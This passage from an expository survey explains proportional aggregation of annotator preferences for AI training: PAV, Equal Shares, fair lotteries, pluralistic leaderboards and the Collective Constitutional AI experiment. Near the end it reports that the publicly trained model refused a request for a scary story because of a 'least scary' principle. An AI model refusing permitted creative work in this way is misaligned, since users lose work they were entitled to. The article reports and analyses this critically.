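Thiele also suggested two faster methods. Sequential PAV adds responses one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the score most. Reverse sequential PAV starts with all the responses and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. Neither guarantees even JR. Papasotiropoulos (2026) proves in *Reverse Sequential Proportional Approval Voting Rule* that the reverse method meets EJR whenever it removes at most two responses, for instance when a developer keeps seven out of nine. When it removes more, a group may get no places, however many it deserves. LiquidFeedback, an online platform for group decisions, uses the reverse method to order proposals. Its developers at first claimed a stronger guarantee than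 the method has, and published a correction after a researcher disproved the claim.

### Spending from equal budgets

The Method of Equal Shares also chooses a proportional slate, but does so by giving annotators budgets to spend. Every response costs 1, and each of the $n$ annotators gets $k/n$, so together they can afford exactly $k$ responses. Annotators pay only for responses they approve. At each step, a response is affordable if its supporters together have at least 1 left. The cost of each affordable response is split as equally as possible among its supporters, and those who can't afford an equal share pay whatever they have left. The rule then buys the response whose largest individual payment is lowest.

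In the example with nine annotators, each starts with a budget of 1/3. The six pay 1/6 each for $a_1$ and 1/6 each for $a_2$, which uses up their budgets. The other three pay 1/3 each for $b_1$. This gives the same slate as PAV.

Annotators' budgets may not be enough to fill the slate. Suppose the eleven annotators each approve their first and second choices, and a developer wants two responses. Each annotator has a budget of 2/11, and everyone approves C, so C costs each of them 1/11. The six who approve B then have 6/11 left between them and the five who approve A have 5/11, so neither group can pay the price of 1 for a second response. Lackner and Skowron recommend completing the slate with Lars Edvard Phragmén's rule, which increases all budgets at the same rate until the supporters of some response can afford it. B's supporters can afford theirs first, so the slate is $\{B,C\}$, which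 is also PAV's choice. If everyone approves only a favorite, this procedure and PAV both choose $\{A,B\}$. Even a proportional slate therefore depends on where annotators set their approval thresholds, and a large group can lose its favorite when annotators approve more responses.

Equal Shares meets EJR+ because it keeps individual payments low. If $\ell n/k$ annotators approve a response, they can split its cost equally, each paying $1/\ell$ of their starting budget. While the response is unselected and all of them can still pay this share, the rule never charges any of them more than this for another response. The first annotator who can no longer pay the share must therefore have already paid for at least $\ell$ responses.

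| Rule | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | None, can fail JR | Fast |
| PAV | EJR+ | NP-hard |
| Sequential PAV | None in general, can fail JR | Fast |
| Reverse sequential PAV | EJR if it removes at most two responses | Fast |
| Phragmén's rule used alone | PJR+, can fail EJR | Fast |
| Equal Shares | EJR+ | Fast |

Another condition, core stability, is stronger than EJR, but it neither implies EJR+ nor follows from it. A slate is core-stable if no group of at least $\ell n/k$ annotators, however little their ballots overlap, can name $\ell$ responses that give each member more approved responses than the slate does. The slate $\{c_2,c_3\}$ from the two-annotator example is core-stable but fails EJR+. Dong and Peters write that, as of May 2026, nobody knew whether a core-stable slate always exists.

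None of these rules solves the problem of near-copies. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are one answer in three wordings, a proportional slate shows that answer twice. If a developer merges the copies first, the list becomes $a$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, and any slate of three that includes $a$ gives the other two places to the smaller group. Merging makes sense when a user will read the slate, because a second copy wastes space. In a training set, the second copy gives the larger group's answer the extra weight that the group's size justifies.

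### What proportionality costs

A proportional slate usually has fewer total approvals than a slate of the most approved responses. In the example with nine annotators, the total falls from 18 to 15. It can fall much further on long slates. Suppose 100 annotators fill 100 places. Ten of them approve the same 100 responses, and each of the other 90 approves one response that nobody else does. The 100 most approved responses have 1,000 approvals in total. JR requires a place for each of the 90 responses with a single approval, so only ten places are left for the other group's responses, and the total falls to 190.

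Proportional rules seem to lose far fewer total approvals in real votes. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, analyzed 369 participatory budgeting votes, ignoring the projects' costs and choosing half the projects on each list. Equal Shares often picked more than 90% of the projects that a plain count would pick, whereas a random slate would match half of them. They did not report the loss in total approvals, but it was probably small where the overlap was this high. Papasotiropoulos cites simulations by Lackner and Skowron in which PAV and its two faster versions were among the best compromises between total approvals and representation.

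The guarantees can rule out most possible slates, even though proportional slates look much like popular ones. Earlier experiments with artificial ballots had suggested that the guarantees have little effect, since randomly chosen slates often met the conditions, but the budget votes were more varied. Of the 360 votes for which the calculation finished, many barely constrained the slate, but in 56 at most 5% of possible slates met EJR+. The number of places also mattered. In one Warsaw district, adding a single place sharply changed the share of slates that passed.

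In 189 of the 269 votes that Boehmer and colleagues could solve, they found two slates that met EJR+, a strict proportionality condition, but had no project in common. A developer who only checks that a slate is proportional therefore leaves most of the decision open, and needs a rule such as PAV or Equal Shares to make it. Approval totals also don't reliably show which options a fair slate needs. In another Warsaw vote, a project with a middling total appeared on every sampled slate that met JR.

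### Why annotators might hide an approval

Suppose annotators care only about how many responses on the slate they approve of. If the most approved responses win, nobody can gain by leaving an approved response unmarked. Proportional rules give less weight to annotators who already have an approved response on the slate, so an annotator can gain by leaving one unmarked and appearing unrepresented.

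With two places to fill and two marks from each of the eleven annotators, PAV chooses $\{B,C\}$ by 14 points to 13.5 for $\{A,C\}$. The five who rank A first get only C, which is popular enough to win without their marks. If two of them leave C unmarked, $\{A,C\}$ wins by 12.5 to 12, and all five get two responses they approve. One of them acting alone could force a tie. The same tactic works under Equal Shares, because the two who leave C unmarked keep their whole budget for A. It can benefit even people who see every response as simply good or bad, unlike moving a threshold under single-winner approval voting. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) shows that PAV and its sequential version both have this weakness.

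If everyone reasons the same way, too few may mark C for it to win, and the slate would then leave out the only response that all eleven accept. A developer should therefore keep the running count private on a public panel, where members may coordinate.

### Rankings and the problem of every cutoff

Rankings contain more information than approvals, but strong guarantees are harder to give for them. An annotator casting an approval ballot chooses one cutoff, whereas a ranking can be cut off after any position, and a group might claim representation at any of these cutoffs. Brill and Peters therefore consider treating each annotator's top $r$ responses as approved and requiring EJR+ for every value of $r$.

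This can be impossible even with two annotators and two places. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses $c_1,c_2,c_3,c_4$ and the other ranks them $c_4,c_2,c_3,c_1$. When $r=1$, each annotator deserves a place for their favorite, so the slate must be $\{c_1,c_4\}$. When $r=3$, both approve $c_2$ and $c_3$, but each approves only one response on that slate. Their agreement entitles them to more than that, so the slate must also include $c_2$ or $c_3$, but $c_1$ and $c_4$ already fill both places.

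A weaker version of the guarantee, based on PJR+, can always be satisfied. Equal Shares satisfies it if annotators at first pay only for their top choice, then for their top two, and so on. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses for local elections, does not always satisfy it. Approval ballots allow the stronger guarantee only because they record less information than rankings.

### Leaderboards and sets of reward models

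A leaderboard has to work at many cutoffs, since one user may try the top two models and another the top five. But the best larger slate may not contain the best smaller one. In an example from Papasotiropoulos, three voters approve $a$ and $b$, three approve $a$ and $c$, two approve only $b$, and two approve only $c$. The best single choice is $a$, with six approvals, but PAV's best pair is $\{b,c\}$, because each of the ten voters approves at least one of the two. No ranking can put $a$ first and also have $b$ and $c$ as its top two.

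*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) applies proportional ideas to LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. LMArena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Haghtalab and colleagues instead want the ranking to satisfy local stability, a condition close to JR, which requires that for every $k$, no more than $1/k$ of users prefer any one lower-ranked model to all of the top $k$.

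Suppose 60% of users rank six models $a$ to $f$ in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry ranks $a$, $b$ and $c$ highest, which are the last three choices of the 40%. The researchers construct a second population in which each pair of models has the same win rate as in the first, but everyone's favorite is $a$, $b$ or $c$. One comparison per user isn't enough to distinguish the two populations, so the researchers ask each user for several.

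They tested the new methods on simulated users, built from LMArena's rankings of 20 models in 20 categories of prompt. When users within a category mostly agreed, the Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability at the top four and top five. At a middle level of agreement it did so only at the top five, and when users varied widely it never did. Both new methods were stable throughout. The researchers can prove only a much weaker guarantee. For a single slate, their theorem limits the share of dissatisfied users to a little over $16/k$, which is more than 100% for a top ten and so sets no limit there. The methods also have to choose each comparison based on earlier answers, so they can't run on votes that LMArena has already collected.

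The formal model assumes that each user has a complete ranking and reveals parts of it through comparisons rather than approval ballots. If users tried a list of models and marked the acceptable ones, a developer could apply PAV or Equal Shares directly, but trying 20 models takes far longer than comparing two.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, start from full rankings. Their October 2026 paper asks how to replace $n$ annotators' rankings with $k$ representative ones, each of which could guide a separate reward model. The reward models could then vote on responses as a kind of jury. The paper considers three ways in which the small set might reflect the large one. In each case, a feature shared by at least $tn/k$ of the original rankings must appear in at least $t$ of the new ones:

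- a response is among the top $r$,
- one response ranks above another, or
- a particular set of responses fills the top places, in any order.

For the eleven annotators and three reward models, the rankings A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A meet all three conditions. But the two of the eleven annotators who put C first get a third of the jury, because three seats can't be divided in proportion to groups of five, four and two.

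Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that the first and third conditions can always be met, and that there is a fast method for each. The second condition, which concerns pairs, may be impossible to meet whenever $k$ is at least 2 and $n$ is at least $k+2$. This matters for alignment because developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons. Failures may be rare in practice in the smallest case, which has four annotators and two reward models. The counterexample for that case uses 24 responses, and a computer search found no failure with seven or fewer. The second condition can always be met if the responses lie on a line, such as from most to least in favor of closing the city center, and each annotator likes responses less the further they are from a favorite point.

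The results are purely mathematical and assume that every annotator ranks every response. A developer would still have to find reward models that reproduce the chosen rankings and extend them sensibly to new prompts.

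## Sharing influence across prompts and within the policy

A slate can include a response for each group, but a chatbot usually gives one answer to a prompt, and a training example usually has one target. Developers can still share influence among groups by letting different groups decide different prompts, or by training a policy that gives different answers to the same prompt, with probabilities that reflect how many annotators support each answer.

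### Taking turns across prompts

Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, imagine annotators who rank several responses to each prompt and a developer who then selects one per prompt as a training target. In their example, half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed one, and a sixth the most cautious one. If the developer always selects the response with the most first choices, the first group gets its favorite on every prompt and the others never get theirs.

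Real groups are less stable, since people who agree about city planning may disagree about poems. In research on temporal voting, where voters choose one winner per round, the number of winners a group is entitled to therefore depends on how often its members agree. If $g$ of $n$ annotators all approve a common response on each of $k$ prompts, they are entitled to $gk/n$ winners, rounded down. For example, a group with a quarter of the annotators that agrees on twelve prompts is entitled to three. As with slates, PJR requires three winners that each have at least one member's approval, and EJR requires that a single member approve three winners. These winners can come from any prompts in the set.

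With approval ballots, some selection always meets EJR. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) finds one with a greedy method that serves the groups with the largest claims first, and *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (2025) proves that the stronger EJR+ is always attainable. Checking a selection is harder than checking a slate, because even JR is coNP-hard to verify over rounds. But *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) gives fast methods for finding and checking selections that meet a condition stronger than EJR.

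The Method of Equal Shares is one way to divide the turns. Suppose the eleven annotators judge eleven prompts about city policy, split the same way each time, and mark only their favorites. Each annotator starts with a budget of 1, and each winner costs 1, shared among its supporters. The argument in favor, A, costs its five supporters only 1/5 each, so it wins the first five prompts and uses up their budgets. B then wins four prompts and C two. If everyone also marks a second choice, all eleven annotators approve C, so it costs each of them only 1/11 and wins every prompt.

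### Why rankings give weaker guarantees

As Brill and Peters do for slates, Hazon and colleagues require a single selection to be proportional for every possible choice of cutoffs in the rankings. They consider three versions of this requirement. With a fixed cutoff, each annotator's top $r$ responses count as approved on every prompt. With a per-prompt cutoff, $r$ can change from prompt to prompt but is the same for all annotators. With individual cutoffs, each annotator has a separate $r$ for each prompt.

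EJR fails even the mildest version. Suppose one annotator always ranks three responses $a$, $b$, $c$ and another always ranks them $c$, $b$, $a$. If only first choices count as approvals, each annotator deserves half the prompts, so $a$ and $c$ must both win sometimes. If the top two choices count, both annotators approve $b$ on every prompt, so EJR requires one of them to approve every winner. But the first never approves $c$ and the second never approves $a$, so neither approves every winner when $a$ and $c$ both win sometimes.

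The conflict needs at least three responses. With two responses per prompt, as in many preference datasets, EJR is attainable under fixed or per-prompt cutoffs for groups that agree on every prompt. PJR survives more widely:

| Groups protected | Cutoff | Is PJR always attainable? | What the rule must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that agree on some prompts | Fixed | Yes | All rankings in advance |
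| Those that agree on some prompts | Per prompt | No, and even JR can fail | – |
| Those that agree on every prompt | Fixed or per prompt | Yes | The number of prompts |
| Either kind | Individual | No, and even JR can fail | – |

An example with four annotators shows why the number of prompts matters. Each has a different favorite, and all rank the same compromise second. With two prompts, any two annotators together deserve a winner, so the compromise must win once. With four prompts, each annotator alone deserves a winner, so the four favorites must each win once and the compromise can't win. A rule that picks winners without using the total number of prompts therefore can't choose the first two correctly in both cases.

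A developer with a finished dataset has all the rankings, so the first row of the table is less demanding than it looks. Computation is a bigger obstacle, because Hazon and colleagues' method for that row considers every possible group of annotators. The number of groups grows from about 2,000 with 11 annotators to about a trillion with 40. The theorems also assume that every annotator ranks the responses to every prompt, which rarely happens in annotation projects.

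Under individual cutoffs, no rule does better in the worst case than cycling through the annotators in a fixed order and selecting the next one's favorite on each prompt. If dividing the number of prompts by $n$ leaves a remainder of $s$, no group falls more than $s(n-s)/n$ winners short, rounded down. With eleven annotators, the shortfall is never more than two winners, however many prompts there are.

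If a project assigns one annotator to each prompt, rotates the annotators, and trains the model to imitate their favorite responses, their influence on the training targets is already close to proportional without a formal vote. Fitting a single reward model to the same judgments would lose this proportionality, because a reward model averages over similar prompts. Rotation also misses compromises, since it selects C on only two prompts in eleven even if everyone accepts C.

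*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) reports the closest experiment, which used simulated voters. Its data came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Models of different countries' preferences voted in 100 rounds, with 100 alternatives in each. A single model trained on everyone's combined data, which is how developers usually pool data, agreed with a plain approval count in 84% of rounds. Both agreed less often with the five proportional rules.

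A deployed model does not track which group's turn is next. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) therefore looks for one fixed ranking rule that a group could adopt for a long series of decisions. It learns each person's own rule precisely and then combines the rules, instead of pooling the raw data. A language model trained to imitate selected targets may be unable to distinguish the prompts that A won from those that B won. In that case, turn-taking in the training data becomes random choice in the policy, which gives each kind of answer about as often as the developer selected it.

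### Fair lotteries from approvals

A developer could also choose the lottery directly. If the policy gives response $y$ with probability $p(y)$, annotator $i$ gets an approved response with probability

$$u_i=\sum_{y\in A_i}p(y).$$

Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study such lotteries for voters who simply like or dislike each outcome, using a model that Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong introduced in 2005. They consider several standards of fairness:

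- *Individual fair share.* Every annotator gets an approved response with probability at least $1/n$.
- *Unanimous fair share.* If $g$ annotators submit identical ballots, each gets an approved response with probability at least $g/n$.
- *Group fair share.* For any $g$ annotators, the probability that at least one of them approves the response is at least $g/n$.
- *Average fair share.* If $g$ annotators all approve some common response, their average $u_i$ is at least $g/n$.
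- *Core fair share.* No group of $g$ annotators would do better by controlling a share $g/n$ of the probability and getting nothing from the rest.

Always giving the most approved response can fail all five. The rule that maximizes $\prod_i u_i$, where $u_i$ is the probability that annotator $i$ gets a response they approve, meets all five. If the eleven annotators approve only their favorites, the product is $p(A)^5\,p(B)^4\,p(C)^2$, which is largest when A, B and C have probabilities 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11. If everyone also approves a second choice, C is the only response all eleven approve, so the policy always answers with C and every $u_i$ is 1.

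The proof of average fair share is short. At the maximum, no small shift of probability toward a response $y$ can raise the product, which means that

$$\sum_{i:\,y\in A_i}\frac1{u_i}\le n.$$

A mark therefore has more weight when the policy serves the annotator poorly, much as PAV gives more weight to a first approved response than to a second. Suppose all $g$ members of a group approve $y$. The sum of $1/u_i$ over the group is at most $n$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum of $u_i$ is at least $g^2/n$, and the average $u_i$ is at least $g/n$.

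The conditional utilitarian rule is simpler. It gives each annotator $1/n$ of the probability and places that share on whichever of the annotator's approved responses has the most marks overall, splitting it equally if there is a tie.

| Who also marks a second choice | Approval count | Largest product | Conditional utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | A 5/11, B 4/11, C 2/11 | A 5/11, B 4/11, C 2/11 |
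| Only the two who put C first | B | A 5/11, B 6/11 | A 5/11, B 6/11 |
| Everyone except the four who put B first | C | B 4/9, C 5/9 | B 4/11, C 7/11 |
| Everyone | C | C | C |

In the third row, A's supporters accept C, so neither lottery has to include A. The product rule then gives B's four supporters more than their share of 4/11, because they have no other way to get an approved response. In every row, adding a near-copy of a response with the same approvals would leave every $u_i$ unchanged, because the two versions would share the probability.

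Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule can guarantee individual fair share, always be efficient, and prevent annotators from ever gaining by misreporting. A rule is efficient if no change to the probabilities it assigns would help one annotator without hurting another. The product rule is efficient, but annotators can sometimes gain by misreporting. The conditional utilitarian rule prevents individuals from gaining this way but can be inefficient, though only with at least four responses and five annotators.

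Fairness also lowers total utility. When Aziz and colleagues drew 100 sets of random ballots for ten voters and ten outcomes, the product rule achieved 91% of the highest possible total on average and 78% in the worst case.

These results are about voting. To train a language model by the product rule, a developer would have to predict which responses each annotator would approve and then maximize the average of $\log u_i$. A seemingly easier method uses $\log s(y)$ as the reward, with $\beta=1$ and a base model that gives every response the same probability, so that the policy produces each response in proportion to its marks. This gives the right lottery when each annotator marks one response, but it can fail when they mark more. If everyone also marks C as a second choice, the policy produces A 23% of the time, B 27% and C 50%, although always producing C would satisfy everyone.

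### Seeking proportional influence from comparisons

Two papers from June 2025 try to share influence using only pairwise comparisons, without knowing which annotator made which judgment. As with leaderboards, win rates alone don't determine how many people rank each option first. The win rates among A, B and C would be the same if one annotator ranked them A, C, B, four ranked them B, A, C, four ranked them C, A, B and two ranked them C, B, A. A would then have one first choice instead of five, and C six instead of two.

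Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work with upper limits. Everyone whose favorite is $y$ prefers it to every rival, so the share of such people cannot exceed

$$m(y)=\min_{z\ne y}P(y\succ z),$$

the response's worst win rate. Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. For the eleven annotators, the limits are 5/11 for A, 4/11 for B and 6/11 for C, so the policy gives A 33% of the time, B 27% and C 40%. The supporters of A and B each get 73% of a proportional share, while C gets more than twice its share.

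The method guarantees each group's favorite at least the group's proportional share divided by the sum of the limits. That sum is 15/11 here, and a developer can calculate it from the comparisons. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group with a share $w$ of the annotators cannot raise its favorite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting. However, with $M$ responses, no method based only on win rates can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all cases. Near-copies are also a problem. If annotators split evenly between A and a copy of it, each version has a limit of 5/11, and together they get half the probability.

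Any guarantee of this kind conflicts with always choosing a response that, like C, beats every rival by majority. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares toward the response with the best worst-case win rate. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF and Nash learning beat a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time, but gave some group's favorite zero probability. The proportional version won 60% of the time and gave every group's favorite at least 49% of its proportional share.

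Results with language models are less clear. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and compared it with DPO. The win rates are against the original model, and the last two columns show how much of its proportional share the worst-served group received.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Lowest share, proportional | Lowest share, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
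| Favorite colors | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
| Answers for different levels of expertise | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Answers in different styles | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

Simulated evaluators supplied the color preferences, and GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences about expertise and style, so the experiments don't show how well the method would represent human annotators. Even in simulation, one group's favorite color got only 9% of its proportional share.

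*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a weighted set of reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Each reward model can then guide its own policy. A developer can show users all the policies' answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random for each request according to the weights.

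Finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is NP-hard, but an approximately calibrated set can be small. A number of reward models proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, regardless of the number of annotators. The researchers build the set by training one reward model on the observed vote shares, the next on the remaining error, and so on. They did this with Llama-3-8B on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with judgments derived from model scores. On new prompts, sets of two to four reward models often matched the vote shares better than could any single reward that always sides with one response in a pair. This is a weak baseline, since a single Bradley-Terry reward also predicts intermediate shares. The reward models in each set ranked responses differently, but the researchers tested this only by using them to choose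 among sampled responses, without training a policy for each.

Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee favorites their proportional shares. A set of reward models that matched the alternative rankings above would be perfectly calibrated for the eleven annotators, yet a policy sampled from it would give A, the favorite of five, only one time in eleven. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that such questions can't be answered from pairwise data, and suggest asking annotators for rankings or for the best of several responses. Approval ballots would also help, because each person marks every response they would accept from the whole list.

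### Approving whole policies

Annotators could in principle approve or reject a complete policy instead of single responses. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider a system that acts repeatedly in a changing environment and affects several people with different reward functions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so the set of all policies forms a geometric shape. A person approves a policy if it is better for them than the policies in a share $\alpha$ of the shape's volume, and the rule picks a policy with the most approvals. Multiplying one person's rewards by ten doesn't change which policies they approve, so the rule doesn't need to compare different people's reward scales.

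For a single prompt with responses A, B and C, the possible policies form a triangle. If each annotator cares only about how often the policy gives their favorite response, a policy that gives it with probability $p$ is better for them than a share $1-(1-p)^2$ of the triangle. With $\alpha=0.5$, each annotator needs their favorite at least 29% of the time, so all eleven can approve the same policy. With $\alpha=0.7$, they need it 45% of the time, and the supporters of A and B approve the winning policy. With $\alpha=0.9$, they need it 68% of the time, so only A's five supporters can approve the winner. Approving whole policies therefore doesn't make the result proportional, and which annotators' preferences the winning policy reflects again depends on the threshold.

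Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy satisfies everyone whenever $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, or about 0.37. Finding the most approved policy is NP-hard when $\alpha$ is above 7/8, though standard optimization software solved their simulated test cases within ten minutes. In the simulations, an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different warehouse. On the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well, maximizing the sum of rewards scored 0.44. Approval scored 0.12 with $\alpha=0.8$ and 0.08 with $\alpha=0.9$, and a Borda count scored 0.02.

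The largest simulation had 243 situations and six actions, and the researchers say that going beyond thousands would need better algorithms. A language model has far more possible prompts and responses than that. Measuring policies by volume also makes the results depend on whether the options include near-copies. With three options, a policy that chooses A a third of the time is better for A's supporters than 56% of all policies. If an equally good copy of A is added, a policy that chooses the two versions a third of the time in total is better for them than only 26% of all policies.

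### When should answers vary?

Aziz and colleagues recommend mixing outcomes for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as dividing a television channel's airtime among kinds of program. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they consider a single definite outcome ideal and randomization second best. Requests for a poem or a recipe are frequent and low-stakes. Nobody is misled if the style varies, and a user who dislikes one result can ask for another. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues likewise consider random sampling most valuable for creative work and recommendations, where it also stops a model from repeating a few popular answers.

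A fair lottery is less suited to questions of fact. Suppose seven of the eleven annotators approve only the correct explanation of a chemical reaction, and four approve only a wrong one. An approval count always gives the correct explanation, but the lottery gives the wrong one 36% of the time.

Even a very small share of influence can be unsafe. Individual fair share guarantees each of 1,000 annotators a one-in-a-thousand chance of a response they approve. If one of them approves only dangerous instructions, about 1,000 of every million people who ask will receive them. As with slates, a developer has to exclude such responses first. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. But this test measures disagreement over all prompts, so it could miss a reward model that disagrees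 unusually often only on a few dangerous ones.

It is less clear whether the policy should vary its answers to political questions. If it draws from the annotators' favorites on the prompt about closing the city center, five users in eleven get only the case for closing it and four in eleven get only the case against. The shares are fair to the annotators, but most users see only one side, and someone who asks twice may get opposite advice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues think a neutral answer is often safer on highly contested issues. If all eleven annotators approve C, which presents both cases, the product rule gives it to every user. The method of Kim and colleagues would still give it only 40% of the time, because the win rates don't show that every annotator accepts it.

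Taking turns across prompts avoids contradictory answers to the same prompt, but the theory counts every prompt equally. A group could therefore get its full share of influence through questions of style while losing every question about medical treatment. If a car followed the Moral Machine's voters in turn, it could also spare different people in two identical accidents, depending on whose turn it was.

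## Public votes on written principles

People can also vote on the principles a model should follow instead of on its responses. Developers call such a set of principles a constitution. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that drawing up a constitution is itself a way of aggregating preferences, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

### Agree, disagree or pass

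Polis is an open-source website for discussions among large groups. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants, and can add their own. Taiwan's government used it in a public consultation that led to new rules for ride-sharing services.

In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing a few statements from such votes is the same problem as choosing a slate from approval ballots, with "agree" counting as approval. The "pass" option also avoids the ambiguity of an unmarked response. But most of each ballot is missing. In the Taiwanese discussion, participants submitted 197 statements and each voted on about 11 of them, or 5%.

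Polis displays the statements with the most support among the people who saw them. As with any plain approval count, the larger of two groups can therefore fill the whole display with statements it favors. To counter this, Polis also clusters participants with similar opinions and shows statements that distinguish each cluster, but this doesn't guarantee proportional representation.

### Collective Constitutional AI

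*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, used Polis to write a constitution and trained a model on it. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI model compares two responses according to a written principle and developers train on its choices. People voted on the principles, but the training data were still pairwise comparisons.

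The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. After pilots produced poor data, they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Participants were therefore probably more interested in AI than the average American. The researchers assumed this bias would be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but the filter required more than having heard of it.

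The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that they thought a constitution could not fulfill, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

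To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into opinion groups by their votes, and each statement $s$ then received the score

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}\Pr(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

the product over groups $g$ of the estimated chance that a random member agrees. The software found two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, but both count equally in the product. The cutoff was 0.723. A statement reaches it if 85% of each group agrees, or if everyone in one group and 72.3% of the other do.

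The researchers set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the constitution Anthropic already used. They wanted the two to be comparable and the training to work without changes. But each statement received only about 140 votes on average, so scores near the cutoff have a standard error of roughly 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether some statements were included.

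The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) avoids this by using the agreement rate of the group that agrees least, which would be 85% in both cases. It groups people by demographic characteristics such as age, religion and political party.

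Finally, the researchers merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, which produced a list of 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Without merging, an idea that several people submitted in different words would gain extra weight in training, much as near-copies of a response distort a Borda count.

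### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's standard one. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

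| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Raters would prefer the standard model on harmlessness about 53% of the time, a lead that is only just statistically significant. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias than the standard model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Its answers to opinion-poll questions matched every US political group's answers 2 to 3 percentage points less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. But it answered factual questions more readily. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the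 evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model replied that it had no view.

These tests don't measure whether the model followed each principle, or whether participants would have approved of its responses. One of the 75 principles is "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model refused. People who agree that an AI shouldn't be scary may still want it to write a scary story on request. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior before they vote, which would help them see what a principle implies.

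### When nobody votes on the whole list

A plain approval count requires only the share of people who agree with each statement. A proportional rule also requires data on which statements the same people approve. Suppose half the participants approve only statement 1 and the other half approve only statements 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but a fair slate of two must include statement 1. If each participant votes on at most one of the three, the votes don't show that statements 2 and 3 share the same supporters, and choosing two statements at random omits statement 1 a third of the time.

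Halpern, Kehne and colleagues prove that this problem gets much worse on long lists if the developer decides in advance which statements to show. For some slate sizes, the number of participants needed to guarantee even JR with high probability grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the list would then require about 2,000 times as many participants.

The developer can do much better by using earlier votes to decide what to show next. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues start with any slate of $k$ statements and show each new participant that slate along with some other statements. From the votes, they estimate how much each outside statement would add to the slate's PAV score. They repeatedly swap in the statement that would add the most, as a developer with complete ballots could, until no outside statement would add as much as $n/k$, where $n$ is the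 population size. The slate then meets EJR.

The number of participants this method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of statements, but the guarantee is still impractical. To choose five of 197 statements, with 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, the formula calls for more than four billion participants. If the guarantee covers only groups at least twice as large as EJR requires, the number falls to about 13 million.

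Real discussions are easier than the worst case. The researchers tested their methods on 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants, using a statistical model to fill in the missing votes. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements. A refined version that reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often met a sufficient condition for EJR in 83% of cases. Even with access to every vote, a plain approval count met it in only 62%.

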